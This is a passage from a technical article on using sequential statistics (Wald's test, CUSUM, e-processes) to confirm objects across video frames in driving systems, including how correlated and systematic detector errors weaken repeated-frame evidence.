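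The overshoot also makes the test stricter than intended. Three hits in a row take S to 8.32, past the limit of 6.90, so the actual false alarm probability is about one in 4,600 instead of one in a thousand. Three hits and one miss give 6.76, just short of the limit, so the test doesn't accept the flickering pedestrian from the earlier tables, with hits in frames 1, 2, 4 and 6, until frame 6. If the engineer lowered the limit to 6.75, the test would accept this pedestrian at frame 4. The average would fall to 4.0 frames, and false alarms would still be rarer than required, at about one in 1,900.

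In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out that many users, and at least two software packages, treat Wald's limits as exact. The limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one of them can exceed its target. Using ln(1/α) and ln β instead keeps each error rate within its own target, but the test takes slightly longer. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of that time by enlarging each likelihood ratio as far as the false alarm limit allows, because any excess over the upper limit is wasted. In their simulations, this needed fewer observations than Wald's usual limits and still met both targets.

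Some decisions can also take much longer than the average. With the limit at 6.90, the example test still hasn't reached a decision for about 9% of pedestrians after seven frames and 1.4% after ten. Wald's test sets no deadline, but a car approaching a pedestrian has limited time to respond, so some later tests use limits that move closer together as time runs out.

### An object that appears at an unknown moment

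Wald's test assumes that the object is either present from the first frame or never present. On a road, a pedestrian may step out after several minutes in which the detector correctly reported nothing. If S had no lower limit, it would fall by an average of 1.34 per frame during that time and, like log-odds without a cap, would then be slow to respond. After a minute with no pedestrian, one would need to be in view for 42 seconds just to bring S back to zero.

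The system could instead restart the test each time it decides that nothing is there. The error rate then applies to each test. With nobody in view, a test takes about 3.4 frames by Wald's formula, so the system runs more than 31,000 tests an hour. At a false alarm probability of one in a thousand per test, it could raise around 30 false alarms an hour.

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another distribution afterwards, and the aim is to notice the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician Ewan Page published in 1954 for monitoring factory output:

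W₀ = 0

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

Here ℓₙ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for frame n, and the system raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The only difference from a plain sum is that W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that later evidence would have to cancel first.

In the next table, nobody is in view for the first five frames, but the detector makes one false detection. The flickering pedestrian appears in frame 6.

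| Frame | Detector output | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | −1.56 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | −3.12 | 0 |
| 3 | pedestrian (false) | −0.34 | 2.77 |
| 4 | nothing | −1.90 | 1.21 |
| 5 | nothing | −3.46 | 0 |
| 6 | pedestrian | −0.69 | 2.77 |
| 7 | pedestrian | 2.09 | 5.55 |
| 8 | nothing | 0.53 | 3.99 |
| 9 | pedestrian | 3.30 | 6.76 |
| 10 | nothing | 1.74 | 5.20 |
| 11 | pedestrian | 4.51 | 7.97 |

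The false detection stops affecting the CUSUM within two frames. By frame 11, the CUSUM is 3.46 higher than the plain sum, which still includes the decrease from the first five frames.

### Measuring delay and false alarms

A monitor that runs for ever will eventually raise a false alarm, so a probability of false alarm needs a period to refer to. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, researchers who assume nothing about when the change will happen use the mean time to a false alarm instead. The false alarm rate is one divided by that time:

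false alarm rate = 1 / E∞[T]

T is the frame in which the alarm comes, and E∞ is the average when no object ever appears.

Delay is harder to define, because it can depend on when the object appears and on what the detector reported beforehand. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed using the average delay under the worst combination of the two. Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic measure, which takes the worst moment of appearance but averages over the earlier reports, counting only runs without a false alarm before that moment. Pollak's measure is the largest value over all n of Eₙ[T − n | T ≥ n], where Eₙ is the average when the object appears in frame n. The two measures are equal for CUSUM because its worst case is an object that appears when W is at zero, and W can be at zero from the first frame.

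Lorden proved that CUSUM comes ever closer to the shortest possible worst-case delay as the permitted false alarm rate falls. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it achieves the shortest delay exactly, at every false alarm rate. Like the result of Wald and Wolfowitz, this one requires independent frames and known distributions. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

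delay ≈ ln(mean number of frames to a false alarm) / D

D is the average gain in log likelihood ratio per frame when the object is present, which is 1.91 for the example detector. The limit of one false braking in 10,000 hours is one in 1.08 billion frames. The natural logarithm of 1.08 billion is 20.8, and dividing by D gives a delay of about 11 frames, or 0.36 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels five metres. Allowing one false alarm every hour would shorten the delay by only about five frames.

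The 9-of-13 rule from the previous section does almost as well as CUSUM. Its ninth hit arrives after 11.25 frames on average, and its false alarm rate is similar. A well-chosen count can come this close because every hit in the example has the same weight, so CUSUM does little more than count hits and subtract for misses. CUSUM's advantage grows when it can use the scores themselves. With the two bell curves from the earlier example, each score adds 3.1 on average instead of 1.91, and the delay falls to about seven frames.

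A single-frame threshold is also optimal, but for a different aim. Xie and colleagues describe a proof by Pollak and Abba Krieger that, for a given false alarm rate, it gives the highest probability of detecting a change in the frame in which it happens. It is therefore the right rule when detection one frame later would be useless. Few road hazards are that urgent, but many have some point after which detection is useless, and average delay is a poor measure for those. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection to the classical theory and aims instead for a high probability of detection within a fixed period.

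### When the likelihood ratios are wrong

Logarithmic growth keeps the number of frames small in the example only because the detector is good. If a detector reports a partly hidden pedestrian in 10% of frames, and reports one in 5% of frames when the spot is empty, the average evidence gained per frame drops from 1.91 to 0.02, even with correct likelihood ratios. The test then needs about a thousand frames instead of 11, which takes more than half a minute.

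A system that kept using the likelihood ratios for a fully visible pedestrian would do even worse. With steps of +2.77 and −1.56, W rises on average only if the detector reports the object in more than 36% of frames, so a pedestrian detected less often counts as evidence of an empty road. The same ratios can also cause false alarms. If the detector mistakes a poster for a person in half of all frames, W rises by an average of 0.6 per frame and triggers an alarm in little more than a second.

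One remedy is to compute the sum for many possible detection rates and use the largest. Xie and colleagues note that this generalised method usually must reprocess old frames whenever a new one arrives, so practical versions look back over only a limited window. Another remedy is to let the expected evidence change over time. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts CUSUM to an object that becomes easier to detect as it comes nearer, and compares each frame with the signal expected given the time since the object appeared. Some researchers train a neural network to estimate the likelihood ratio directly.

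### A video detector built on the theory

*Quickest Moving Object Detection* (Dong Lao and Ganesh Sundaramoorthi, 2016) applied quickest change detection to moving objects in video. The method searched for regions that moved differently from the background. It was slow because it reprocessed all earlier frames whenever a new one arrived. *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* (Lao and Sundaramoorthi, 2019) replaced the motion analysis with an ordinary single-frame detector and presented the result as the first real-time video detector with a guaranteed minimum delay.

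Their method starts a candidate path from any box that the detector considers more likely to be an object than background. In each new frame, it predicts the next box on the path by assuming nearly constant velocity, then adjusts the prediction to fit nearby detections. It adds up the evidence from every detected box, even a weak one, that overlaps the path by more than half. A box supports a class to the extent that the detector's probability for that class exceeds the class's prior probability. The method keeps a separate CUSUM for each class, declares an object when any CUSUM reaches the threshold, and drops the path if they all fall to zero.

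Lao and Sundaramoorthi tested their method on 21 road videos from KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, with 917 labelled cars, vans, bicycles and pedestrians. They measured the delay from the first frame in which a human annotator had marked the object. For an object that was never found, they counted the whole time it was in view. They compared their method with several single-frame detectors, each at a range of thresholds. Their method had a lower average delay with every detector and at every false alarm rate tested, and it found more objects. Its delay was also lower when they counted only the objects each method found.

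Two versions of the detector SSD, SSD300 and SSD512, which work on images of 300 by 300 and 512 by 512 pixels, performed almost identically when each frame was judged separately. When evidence was added up over time, SSD512 detected objects faster, which Lao and Sundaramoorthi attribute to more consistent results from frame to frame. They also found that a fast, noisy detector run on many frames could use less computing time per object than a slower, more accurate one run on a few. The step that adds up the evidence ran at 40 to 100 frames a second, and the whole system with SSD300 ran at 24 to 38.

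These results are good, but they don't establish the guarantee of minimum delay. The real-time version is an approximation that fixes each path as it goes, and Lao and Sundaramoorthi state that it has no theoretical guarantee. It performed about as well as the full version in their tests, but those tests used only two detectors and one set of videos.

The full version's guarantee depends on independent frames. Lao and Sundaramoorthi argue that, given the object's class and path, only random disturbances remain, and they assume these are independent between frames. Neighbouring frames of real video share many errors, so repeated frames can be much weaker evidence than the sum implies.

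The theory also needs true likelihoods. The method treats the detector's confidence scores as class probabilities, although such scores generally aren't real probabilities. It also includes a constant that Lao and Sundaramoorthi set by experiment for each detector. A larger constant makes the evidence build up more slowly but tolerates more missed frames. Because this hand-set constant is part of the sum, the threshold no longer corresponds to a known false alarm rate, and an engineer has to find the right threshold by testing.

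The experiments also measure false alarms differently from the theory. CUSUM's optimality concerns false alarms per unit of time, while Lao and Sundaramoorthi report the share of declared detections that are false. If a detector raises one false alarm an hour, that share is 0.1% on a city street where it also makes 999 correct detections in the hour, but 50% on a quiet country road where it makes only one. A low share on KITTI's busy streets therefore does not show how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

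Finally, the comparison with single-frame thresholds shows the benefit of combining frames, but it doesn't show that CUSUM is faster than a tracker with an ordinary confirmation rule, which most vehicles would otherwise use.

### A false alarm limit that holds whenever the test stops

A conventional statistical test fixes the amount of data in advance. If someone repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate on 20 separate batches of frames and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm is 64%. Wald's test avoids this by fixing its stopping rule in advance. E-processes, a newer family of methods, keep the false alarm limit valid whatever the reason for stopping.

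An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If there is nothing to detect, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone stops. It resembles the money of a gambler playing at fair or unfavourable odds, who can't expect to profit even by changing the stakes or choosing when to stop. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that, when there is nothing to detect, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A system that raises an alarm at 1,000 therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever raising a false one.

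The product of likelihood ratios in the running example is an e-process. At an empty spot, a frame multiplies it by 16 with probability 0.05 and by 0.21 with probability 0.95, so the average factor is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1. Fischer and Ramdas use the same argument to justify ln(1/α) as the upper limit in Wald's test.

E-processes also work without exact distributions, as long as the average factor, given everything seen so far, is at most 1. In the example, the chance of a false detection in each frame must be at most 5%, whatever the earlier frames contained. The frames need not be independent, but a detector that keeps mistaking the same post for a person violates this requirement, and the limit no longer holds.

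In continuous monitoring, a single e-process, like the plain sum, shrinks during a long quiet period and then takes time to recover. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that limiting the probability of any false alarm over an unlimited time makes the detection delay grow with the time of the change, typically in proportion to the logarithm of that time. The alternative is to start a new e-process at every frame and combine them by adding them or taking the largest. With likelihood ratios, taking the largest gives CUSUM.

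The combined version guarantees a minimum mean time to a false alarm. As *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out, a guarantee on the mean alone would allow a system to bunch its false alarms near the start. A brake could fire in the first minute of one journey in ten and still have a good average if it stayed quiet for years on the other nine. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that the combined e-processes rule this out. If the guaranteed mean is b frames, the probability of a false alarm in the first t frames is at most t/b. With a mean of 10,000 hours, the risk in the first hour is at most one in 10,000.

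### Detecting that a tracker has failed

In February 2026, an e-process was put to work on tracking itself. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used one to notice when a tracker has lost its object or moved to the wrong one. They give the tracker a quality score M between 0 and 1 in each frame and set a minimum acceptable level ε. The evidence of failure is then:

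X₀ = 1

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ (ε − Mₜ))

X grows when quality is below ε, and shrinks or stays the same when quality is above ε. The number λ corresponds to the gambler's stake. The method sets λ using only earlier frames, and raises it when recent quality has been consistently poor. The method issues an alert when X reaches 10, which limits the probability of a false alert to 10% per video.

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four public collections, with 50 slightly altered copies of every video. For the main results, M measured how well the tracker's box matched the true one, and a tracker failed if the match stayed below ε for two seconds. False alerts stayed within the 10% limit for every combination of tracker, collection and rule for setting λ. One collection, GOT-10k, had no false alerts. The delays varied much more than the false alert rates did.

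| Videos | Frames per second | Mean delay in frames | Mean delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB-100 | 30 | 26–45 | 0.9–1.5 |
| TrackingNet | 30 | 35–57 | 1.2–1.9 |
| GOT-10k | 10 | 21–28 | 2.1–2.8 |
| LaSOT | 30 | 102–178 | 3.4–5.9 |

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues consider these delays generally low, and most individual delays were shorter than the means, which a few very late alerts raised. They suggest that delays were long on LaSOT because its objects move slowly, so the match between the boxes worsens gradually. An alert after one or two seconds may be early enough to restart a surveillance tracker or call an operator, but it is too late for emergency braking. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres in the shortest mean delay and 82 metres in the longest.

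Part of the delay is built into the method. It limits λ so that X grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per frame, even when the quality score is zero, so X needs at least six frames to grow from 1 to 10. Real failures add to the delay because they are rarely that clear, and so does the method's smoothing of the quality scores. Shortening the window of past frames used to set λ reduced the delays for one of the two rules tested.

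A stricter false alarm limit would add more delay. Ten percent per video is a loose limit for a safety function. If a system began a new test every 20 seconds, roughly the length of an OTB-100 video, that limit would allow 18 false alerts an hour. At a limit of one in a million per test, X would have to reach a million, and the minimum would rise from six frames to 35, which is more than a second at 30 frames a second.

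The main results also depend on the object's true position, which the method uses to measure how well the tracker's box matches the true one. A working system doesn't have this information. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues therefore tried quality scores based on the tracker's own signals, such as how closely the best-matching part of the image resembles the object, but these scores were less stable. In a video of a sheep that the tracker lost after a rapid movement, the resemblance stayed high, so X didn't grow and the method never raised an alert. The guarantee limits only false alerts, so it doesn't ensure an alert when the tracker follows the wrong thing and its quality score stays high.

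## Why repeated frames are weaker evidence than they seem

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that frames are independent, but the network receives nearly the same picture in neighbouring frames. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) describe the extreme case in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*. A robot that stands still in front of a static scene should expect no new information after a handful of images, because only sensor noise differs between them.

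### The running example with errors that persist

The example detector reports a pedestrian at an empty spot in 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of five false hits in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003. If a false hit instead persists into the next frame 80% of the time, while the overall rate stays at 5%, the first hit still has a probability of 0.05, but each of the next four has a probability of 0.8. The probability of five in a row is then about 0.02, which is roughly 65,000 times higher. A test that counted false alarms per frame would not reveal this difference, because the per-frame rate is the same in both cases.

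Misses behave the same way. The detector misses a real pedestrian in 20% of frames, so five misses in a row would have a probability of 0.0003 if frames were independent. With 80% persistence, the probability is 0.08, or about one five-frame window in twelve.

The next table repeats the earlier comparison of confirmation rules at the post, with and without this persistence.

| Rule | False confirmations, independent frames | False confirmations, 80% persistence |
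|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5,130 per hour | 1,080 per hour |
| 3 of 5 | 69 per hour | 680 per hour |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 31 hours | 440 per hour |
| 9 of 13 | 0.8 in 10,000 hours | 190 per hour |

The single-frame rule improves because the same number of false hits now falls into fewer, longer runs, but every other rule gets worse. The 9-of-13 rule, which previously met the limit of one false braking in 10,000 hours, now reduces false alarms only about sixfold compared with the single-frame rule. A rule requiring consecutive hits would need 74 of them, or two and a half seconds, to get back under the limit. The 80% figure is invented but modest, since it makes the average false hit last five frames, or a sixth of a second.

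Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. For a simple correlated series of n frames it is:

effective n ≈ n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in one frame and the next, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.2 / 1.8, so nine frames are worth one. (The 80% persistence in the example corresponds to a slightly lower ρ, 0.79 for false hits and 0.75 for misses, because some repeats would have happened by chance.)

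The formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, to ρ², ρ³ and so on, and that the average and spread of the errors stay constant. It also assumes a long run of frames. At ρ = 0.8, the full calculation gives the equivalent of 1.7 independent frames for a run of nine, compared with 1 from the formula, and 10.5 for a run of ninety, compared with 10.

By adding up the scores of nine independent frames, the example detector found 93% of pedestrians at one false alarm per billion frames. With ρ = 0.8, nine frames are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. The gap between the detector's two bell curves then grows to only 3.3 standard deviations instead of 7.5, and it finds 0.3% of pedestrians at the same false-alarm rate.

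### How long real errors last

Few measurements exist of how long detector errors last, because the usual benchmarks score each frame separately. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show two cases from the KITTI driving videos, which were recorded at ten frames a second. These cases illustrate that errors can persist, but they don't establish a typical duration. In one, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames, or 0.3 seconds, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs laser light. In the other, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together look like a car, and the false detection lasts until the viewing angle has changed.

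Other evidence is indirect. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) tested a warning system on twelve recordings. The system raised 190 false alarms in about 40,000 frames where no collision was less than a second away. Two recordings contained 129 of those false alarms and 184 of the 297 misses, while three recordings had no false alarms. Persistent errors would produce this pattern, though if those two recordings were much longer than the others, their length would explain part of it.

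*TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a three-dimensional detector's internal signals for signs of an error. When set to catch 95% of errors, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 82.6% with one frame and 77.4% with eight. If its scores followed bell curves like those in the running example, eight independent frames would have reduced the rate to about 36%. On that assumption, the eight actual frames provided roughly as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

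For driving, how long a detector loses an object at a time matters more than how many frames it misses in total. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an automated car followed another vehicle while its detector failed in controlled ways. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but did not fall further above that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect.

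*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) makes the same point in a safety case about a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. The example detector has a miss rate of 20%. The probability of fourteen misses in a row is one in six billion if frames are independent, but one in 91 if each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

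### Errors that more frames cannot remove

Correlation of this kind fades, so a system that waits long enough eventually gets new evidence, but other errors persist however long it waits. A life-size pedestrian on a billboard looks like a pedestrian in every frame. A radar that measures height poorly gets a strong, steady echo from a bridge over the road and may be unable to distinguish the bridge from a stopped lorry. A network trained without examples of overturned trailers may miss one at every distance.

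These are systematic errors. If each measurement contains a constant error b and an independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average over n frames is:

b² + σ² / n

More frames shrink only the second term, but the system's calculated confidence keeps rising. Suppose the example detector reports the billboard figure in 80% of frames, the same rate as for a real person. After one second, a tracker that starts from a 1% chance of a pedestrian and treats the frames as independent will calculate odds of more than 10²² to 1 that a pedestrian is there.

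A better calculation allows for lookalikes. Suppose one empty spot in a thousand contains something that the detector treats exactly like a person. A run of detections, however long, is then at most 1,000 times as probable with a person as without one, so an existence probability that starts at 1% can rise only to 91%. This limit is a second reason to cap the log-odds, besides keeping the tracker quick to respond. The first frames bring the estimate close to 91%, and after that only a different kind of evidence can help distinguish a person from a lookalike.

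There is also a limit to how much repeated frames can reduce misses. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) studies obstacle detection for driverless freight trains and sorts images into classes within which the network always gives the same result. Some of these classes may consist entirely of obstacles that the network misses. A train approaching such an obstacle could take hundreds of pictures that all fall in the same class, and the network would miss the obstacle in every one.

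The test for undiscovered classes borrows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. The tester draws random obstacle images until every known class has appeared, and repeats this many times. The more images the tester draws without finding a new class, the less likely it is that a common class remains undiscovered. This reasoning is sound for obstacles like those in the image collection, but it cannot cover a kind of obstacle that nobody photographed.

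### Flashing lights

Emergency vehicles produce an error that varies over time, but not randomly. Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the flashing lights could have contributed. They filmed cars fitted with such lights through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recordings.

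In the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence in the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dropping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. The effect was strongest in the dark and varied between lamp sets. Across the patterns of a red and blue set, Faster R-CNN's confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames, while a blue set caused hardly any loss.

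With one set of blue lights, the detectors' confidence scores followed the lamp's brightness, and both pulsed about 1.3 times a second. At 30 frames a second, each pulse lasts 23 frames. If the lamp pushed the score below the threshold for half of each pulse, the detector would miss the car for 11 or 12 frames in a row during every pulse. If a detector instead missed 20% of frames independently, the probability of it missing a particular run of 11 frames would be one in 49 million.

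Feldman and colleagues also added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, and found that none made up for the loss. But they compared confidence scores, which such trackers largely take from the detector, so the test does not show how often a tracker would have dropped the car.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, cleans each frame instead of waiting for better ones. One network removes the flare, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, processes the cleaned frame. The original detector still processes the original frame, and a final step merges the two sets of detections. On real videos of emergency vehicles, flare removal and retraining raised the average confidence of YOLOv3, an older YOLO version, from 0.50 to 0.71 and its minimum from 0.18 to 0.59. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 0.63 to 0.81. SSD's average rose only from 0.49 to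 0.56, and its scores varied slightly more than before.

The benefit depends on the threshold. All the YOLOv3 detections scored above 0.5 after the change, compared with 51% before, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. The evaluation covers confidence and speed but not false alarms, which merging two detectors' outputs could increase. It also does not establish what caused the crashes, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or the crash recordings.

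### Deliberate deception

Researchers have deliberately deceived driver-assistance cameras, in some studies with projected images. Persistence rules, which require several frames to confirm an object, give partial protection. They filter out an image that vanishes sooner, but an image that stays in view counts as a steady detection like any other.

Trackers can also prolong a deception. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, a track could stay wrong for up to two seconds after the detector had recovered. A stricter confirmation rule would have made this worse, because the tracker would have taken longer to accept the real object again.

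### Spacing frames and counting them once

The simplest correction is to count only frames that are spaced apart. If the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 with each frame, two frames that are ten apart have a correlation of only 0.11. Three seconds of video then give nine observations, equivalent to about seven independent ones. All ninety frames together were equivalent to about ten, so spacing discards some information. But it makes the system much less overconfident, because counting seven independent observations as nine is a much smaller error than counting ten as ninety. Nine observations at that spacing still take 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 37 metres. Spacing also doesn't help with a billboard, which can cause the same error in every frame.

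Changing viewpoint can add more evidence than pausing between measurements. Velez and colleagues had a robot learn how strongly its measurements from nearby positions were correlated, then plan its route to include more informative positions when the information was worth the detour. This improved detection of indoor doors and signs, both in simulation and on a real robot. A car can't make a detour to inspect a pedestrian. Its movement changes its view of objects beside the road, but an object straight ahead, which it may have to brake for, mostly just looks larger as the car approaches.

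Systems can also create correlation by using the same data twice. If a detector averages the last five frames and reports after each one, consecutive reports share four of their five frames, so their correlation is 0.8 even if the frames are independent. A tracker that counts five consecutive reports as five independent observations receives little more information than one report contains. The designer can avoid this by passing on only every fifth report, or by sending the tracker single-frame detections and combining them only there.

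### Modelling the correlation

A system can keep every frame and give each one its correct weight, which depends on the frames before it. In the persistent version of the running example, a hit follows a hit 95% of the time if there is a pedestrian and 80% of the time if there is only a post. The likelihood ratio of a repeated hit is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19, instead of 16. Five hits in a row multiply the odds of a pedestrian by 32, whereas treating the frames as independent would multiply them by about a million. If the starting probability of a pedestrian is 1%, the five hits raise it to 24% instead of 99.99%.

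Correct weights remove the overconfidence and show that the frames held little evidence. The average gain in log likelihood ratio falls from 1.91 to 0.16 per frame. With false alarms held to one in 10,000 hours, the approximate formula for CUSUM's delay then gives a detection time of about 131 frames instead of 11. The longer delay is 4.4 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 61 metres.

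Motro and Ghosh built this idea into a vehicle tracker. They gave each tracked object a hidden state, detectable or not, which tends to persist from frame to frame. For a car with an existence probability of 0.999 and a 5% chance of a miss, three misses lower the probability to 0.11 if the tracker assumes misses are independent. With their persistence model, it falls only to 0.875, so the tracker is much more likely to recognise the car when it reappears.

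The tracker also follows false detections. It gives each track a probability of being genuine, which rises if the object moves and falls if it looks like a stationary object that is detected from only one angle. It was tested on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and scored with MOTA, which deducts misses, false boxes and identity switches from 100. Modelling persistent false detections raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a simple one. Modelling persistent misses added 0.2 and 1.3 points respectively.

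Persistence figures are hard to find. They vary with the detector, the weather and the object, and a value measured on clear roads may be far too low in fog. An engineer without these figures can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible values and check whether the decision changes.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

A sensor that works on a different principle can correct errors that more frames from the same sensor cannot. A lidar measures the billboard as a flat surface, and a camera shows that the radar's echo comes from a bridge. Suppose a lidar finds a body-shaped object at 90% of the places where a pedestrian stands, but at only 2% of the places where the camera sees a lookalike. A lidar detection then has a likelihood ratio of 45, and a single one would raise the existence probability from the camera's ceiling of 91% to 99.8%.

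*Failing to Learn* (2017) offers some support from simulated driving scenes. It looked for detector errors by comparing frames over time and by comparing the views of two side-by-side cameras. For one detector, the comparison over time flagged 13,205 suspected errors and the comparison between cameras 8,572, but only 2,637 appeared in both lists. Some of the flags will have been wrong, so the figures overstate how many real errors only one method found. Still, the second camera clearly provided information that the earlier frames had not.

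Adding a sensor can make the result worse. Motro and Ghosh added a sparse lidar to a camera detector that scored 42.6 on its own. The lidar repeatedly detected objects that were not vehicles. The score fell to 33.4 when the tracker did not model these detections as persistent, and rose to 46.5 when it did. Sensors can also share causes of failure. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidars, and two networks trained on the same labels may have the same gaps.

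### Independence in safety calculations

Assessments of train obstacle detection can depend heavily on this assumption. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) consider driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h and take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate of undetected obstacles. Each detection module has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. This adds false alarms, but those mainly cause delays.

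Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels fail independently, both miss 0.04², or 0.16%. With an obstacle or a degraded image about twice a day, one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, far too often. They therefore combine three modules and brake if the three disagree, so the train is in danger only if all six channels miss:

(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

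That rate is almost 300 times lower than required. But if all three modules always failed on the same obstacles, the rate would stay at 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,300 times the limit. To meet the limit, all six channels can miss the same obstacle at most once in about 830,000 obstacles.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by finding which pixels determined each channel's result and testing statistically whether the two channels rely on related parts of the image. If they do, the network needs retraining or a different structure. This is a sensible way to find strong dependence, but it is much less convincing as support for a joint failure rate of one in 830,000, because two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a grey object in poor light. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues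 rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous systems.

The design does not use successive images to confirm obstacles. Treating a second image as independent would square each channel's miss rate, reducing it from 4% to 0.16%, even though that image would show the same obstacle a moment later. The design instead uses successive images to detect failing cameras. A series of identical images without shapes suggests fog, while white noise suggests snow or a sandstorm. Either triggers an emergency stop.

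In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives requirements for an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs. The system confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images, and it may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai uses the binomial formula to conclude that a miss rate of 10% per image is low enough to meet this limit.

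If each miss had an 80% chance of being followed by another, the first seven images alone would all miss the sign with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8⁶, or 2.6%, which is 130 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, defends the formula only as a way to set requirements, and insists that engineers verify the finished system on correlated data. The test therefore has to count how often whole sequences fail, not just how often single images do.

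Correlation also increases the number of images needed for testing. Pai calculates that checking the miss rate with the desired precision takes 26,393 independent images, but would take about 240,000 if the images came from continuous video with a correlation of 0.8.

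## Detectors that use several frames, and how their stability is measured

A tracker works with boxes and scores, so it can't use anything in the image that the detector left out. A neural network that takes in several frames can combine them earlier, before reducing each one to a list of boxes. The simplest way is to stack the frames into one input. A lidar detector, for example, can merge its last four scans, so that more laser points fall on a distant pedestrian. Wang and colleagues tried this on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings. Using four scans instead of one raised the detector PV-RCNN's score from 75.8 to 81.1 out of 100 for pedestrians, and from 78.3 to 80.5 for vehicles. The larger input also takes much more computing.

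A recurrent network avoids reprocessing old frames by keeping a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, and updating it with each new frame. Other networks store the features of earlier frames (the internal numbers that describe each part of an image), shift them to account for movement, and add them to the current frame's features. Several recent driving detectors store a list of possible objects instead.

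### One driving detector, step by step

*ExQuery* (2026) describes a detector that uses several cameras around a car. The detector represents each possible object by a query, a set of numbers that the network gradually refines. Part of the query gives the object's position, size, heading and velocity, and the rest describes its class and appearance.

For each frame, the network converts the camera images into features. It then combines a set of queries learned in training with queries saved from earlier frames. A transformer updates each query with information from the relevant parts of the images, and output layers turn the result into a class score and a box. The network saves its most confident predictions along with their features. When the next frame arrives, it corrects their positions for the car's movement and uses them as queries.

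*DQ3D* (2025), which describes a similar detector, writes this correction as:

p′ = E₂⁻¹ E₁ p

Here p is the object's position relative to the car in the old frame. The matrix E₁ converts p into a fixed position on the ground, and E₂⁻¹ converts that into a position relative to the car in the new frame. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead of the car is 13 metres ahead half a second later. The detector also feeds the object's velocity and the elapsed time into small networks that adjust the query for the object's own movement.

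The cycle resembles a tracker's prediction and correction, but the network learns from examples how much to rely on an old query when the new image conflicts with it, instead of using a gain or gate set by the designer.

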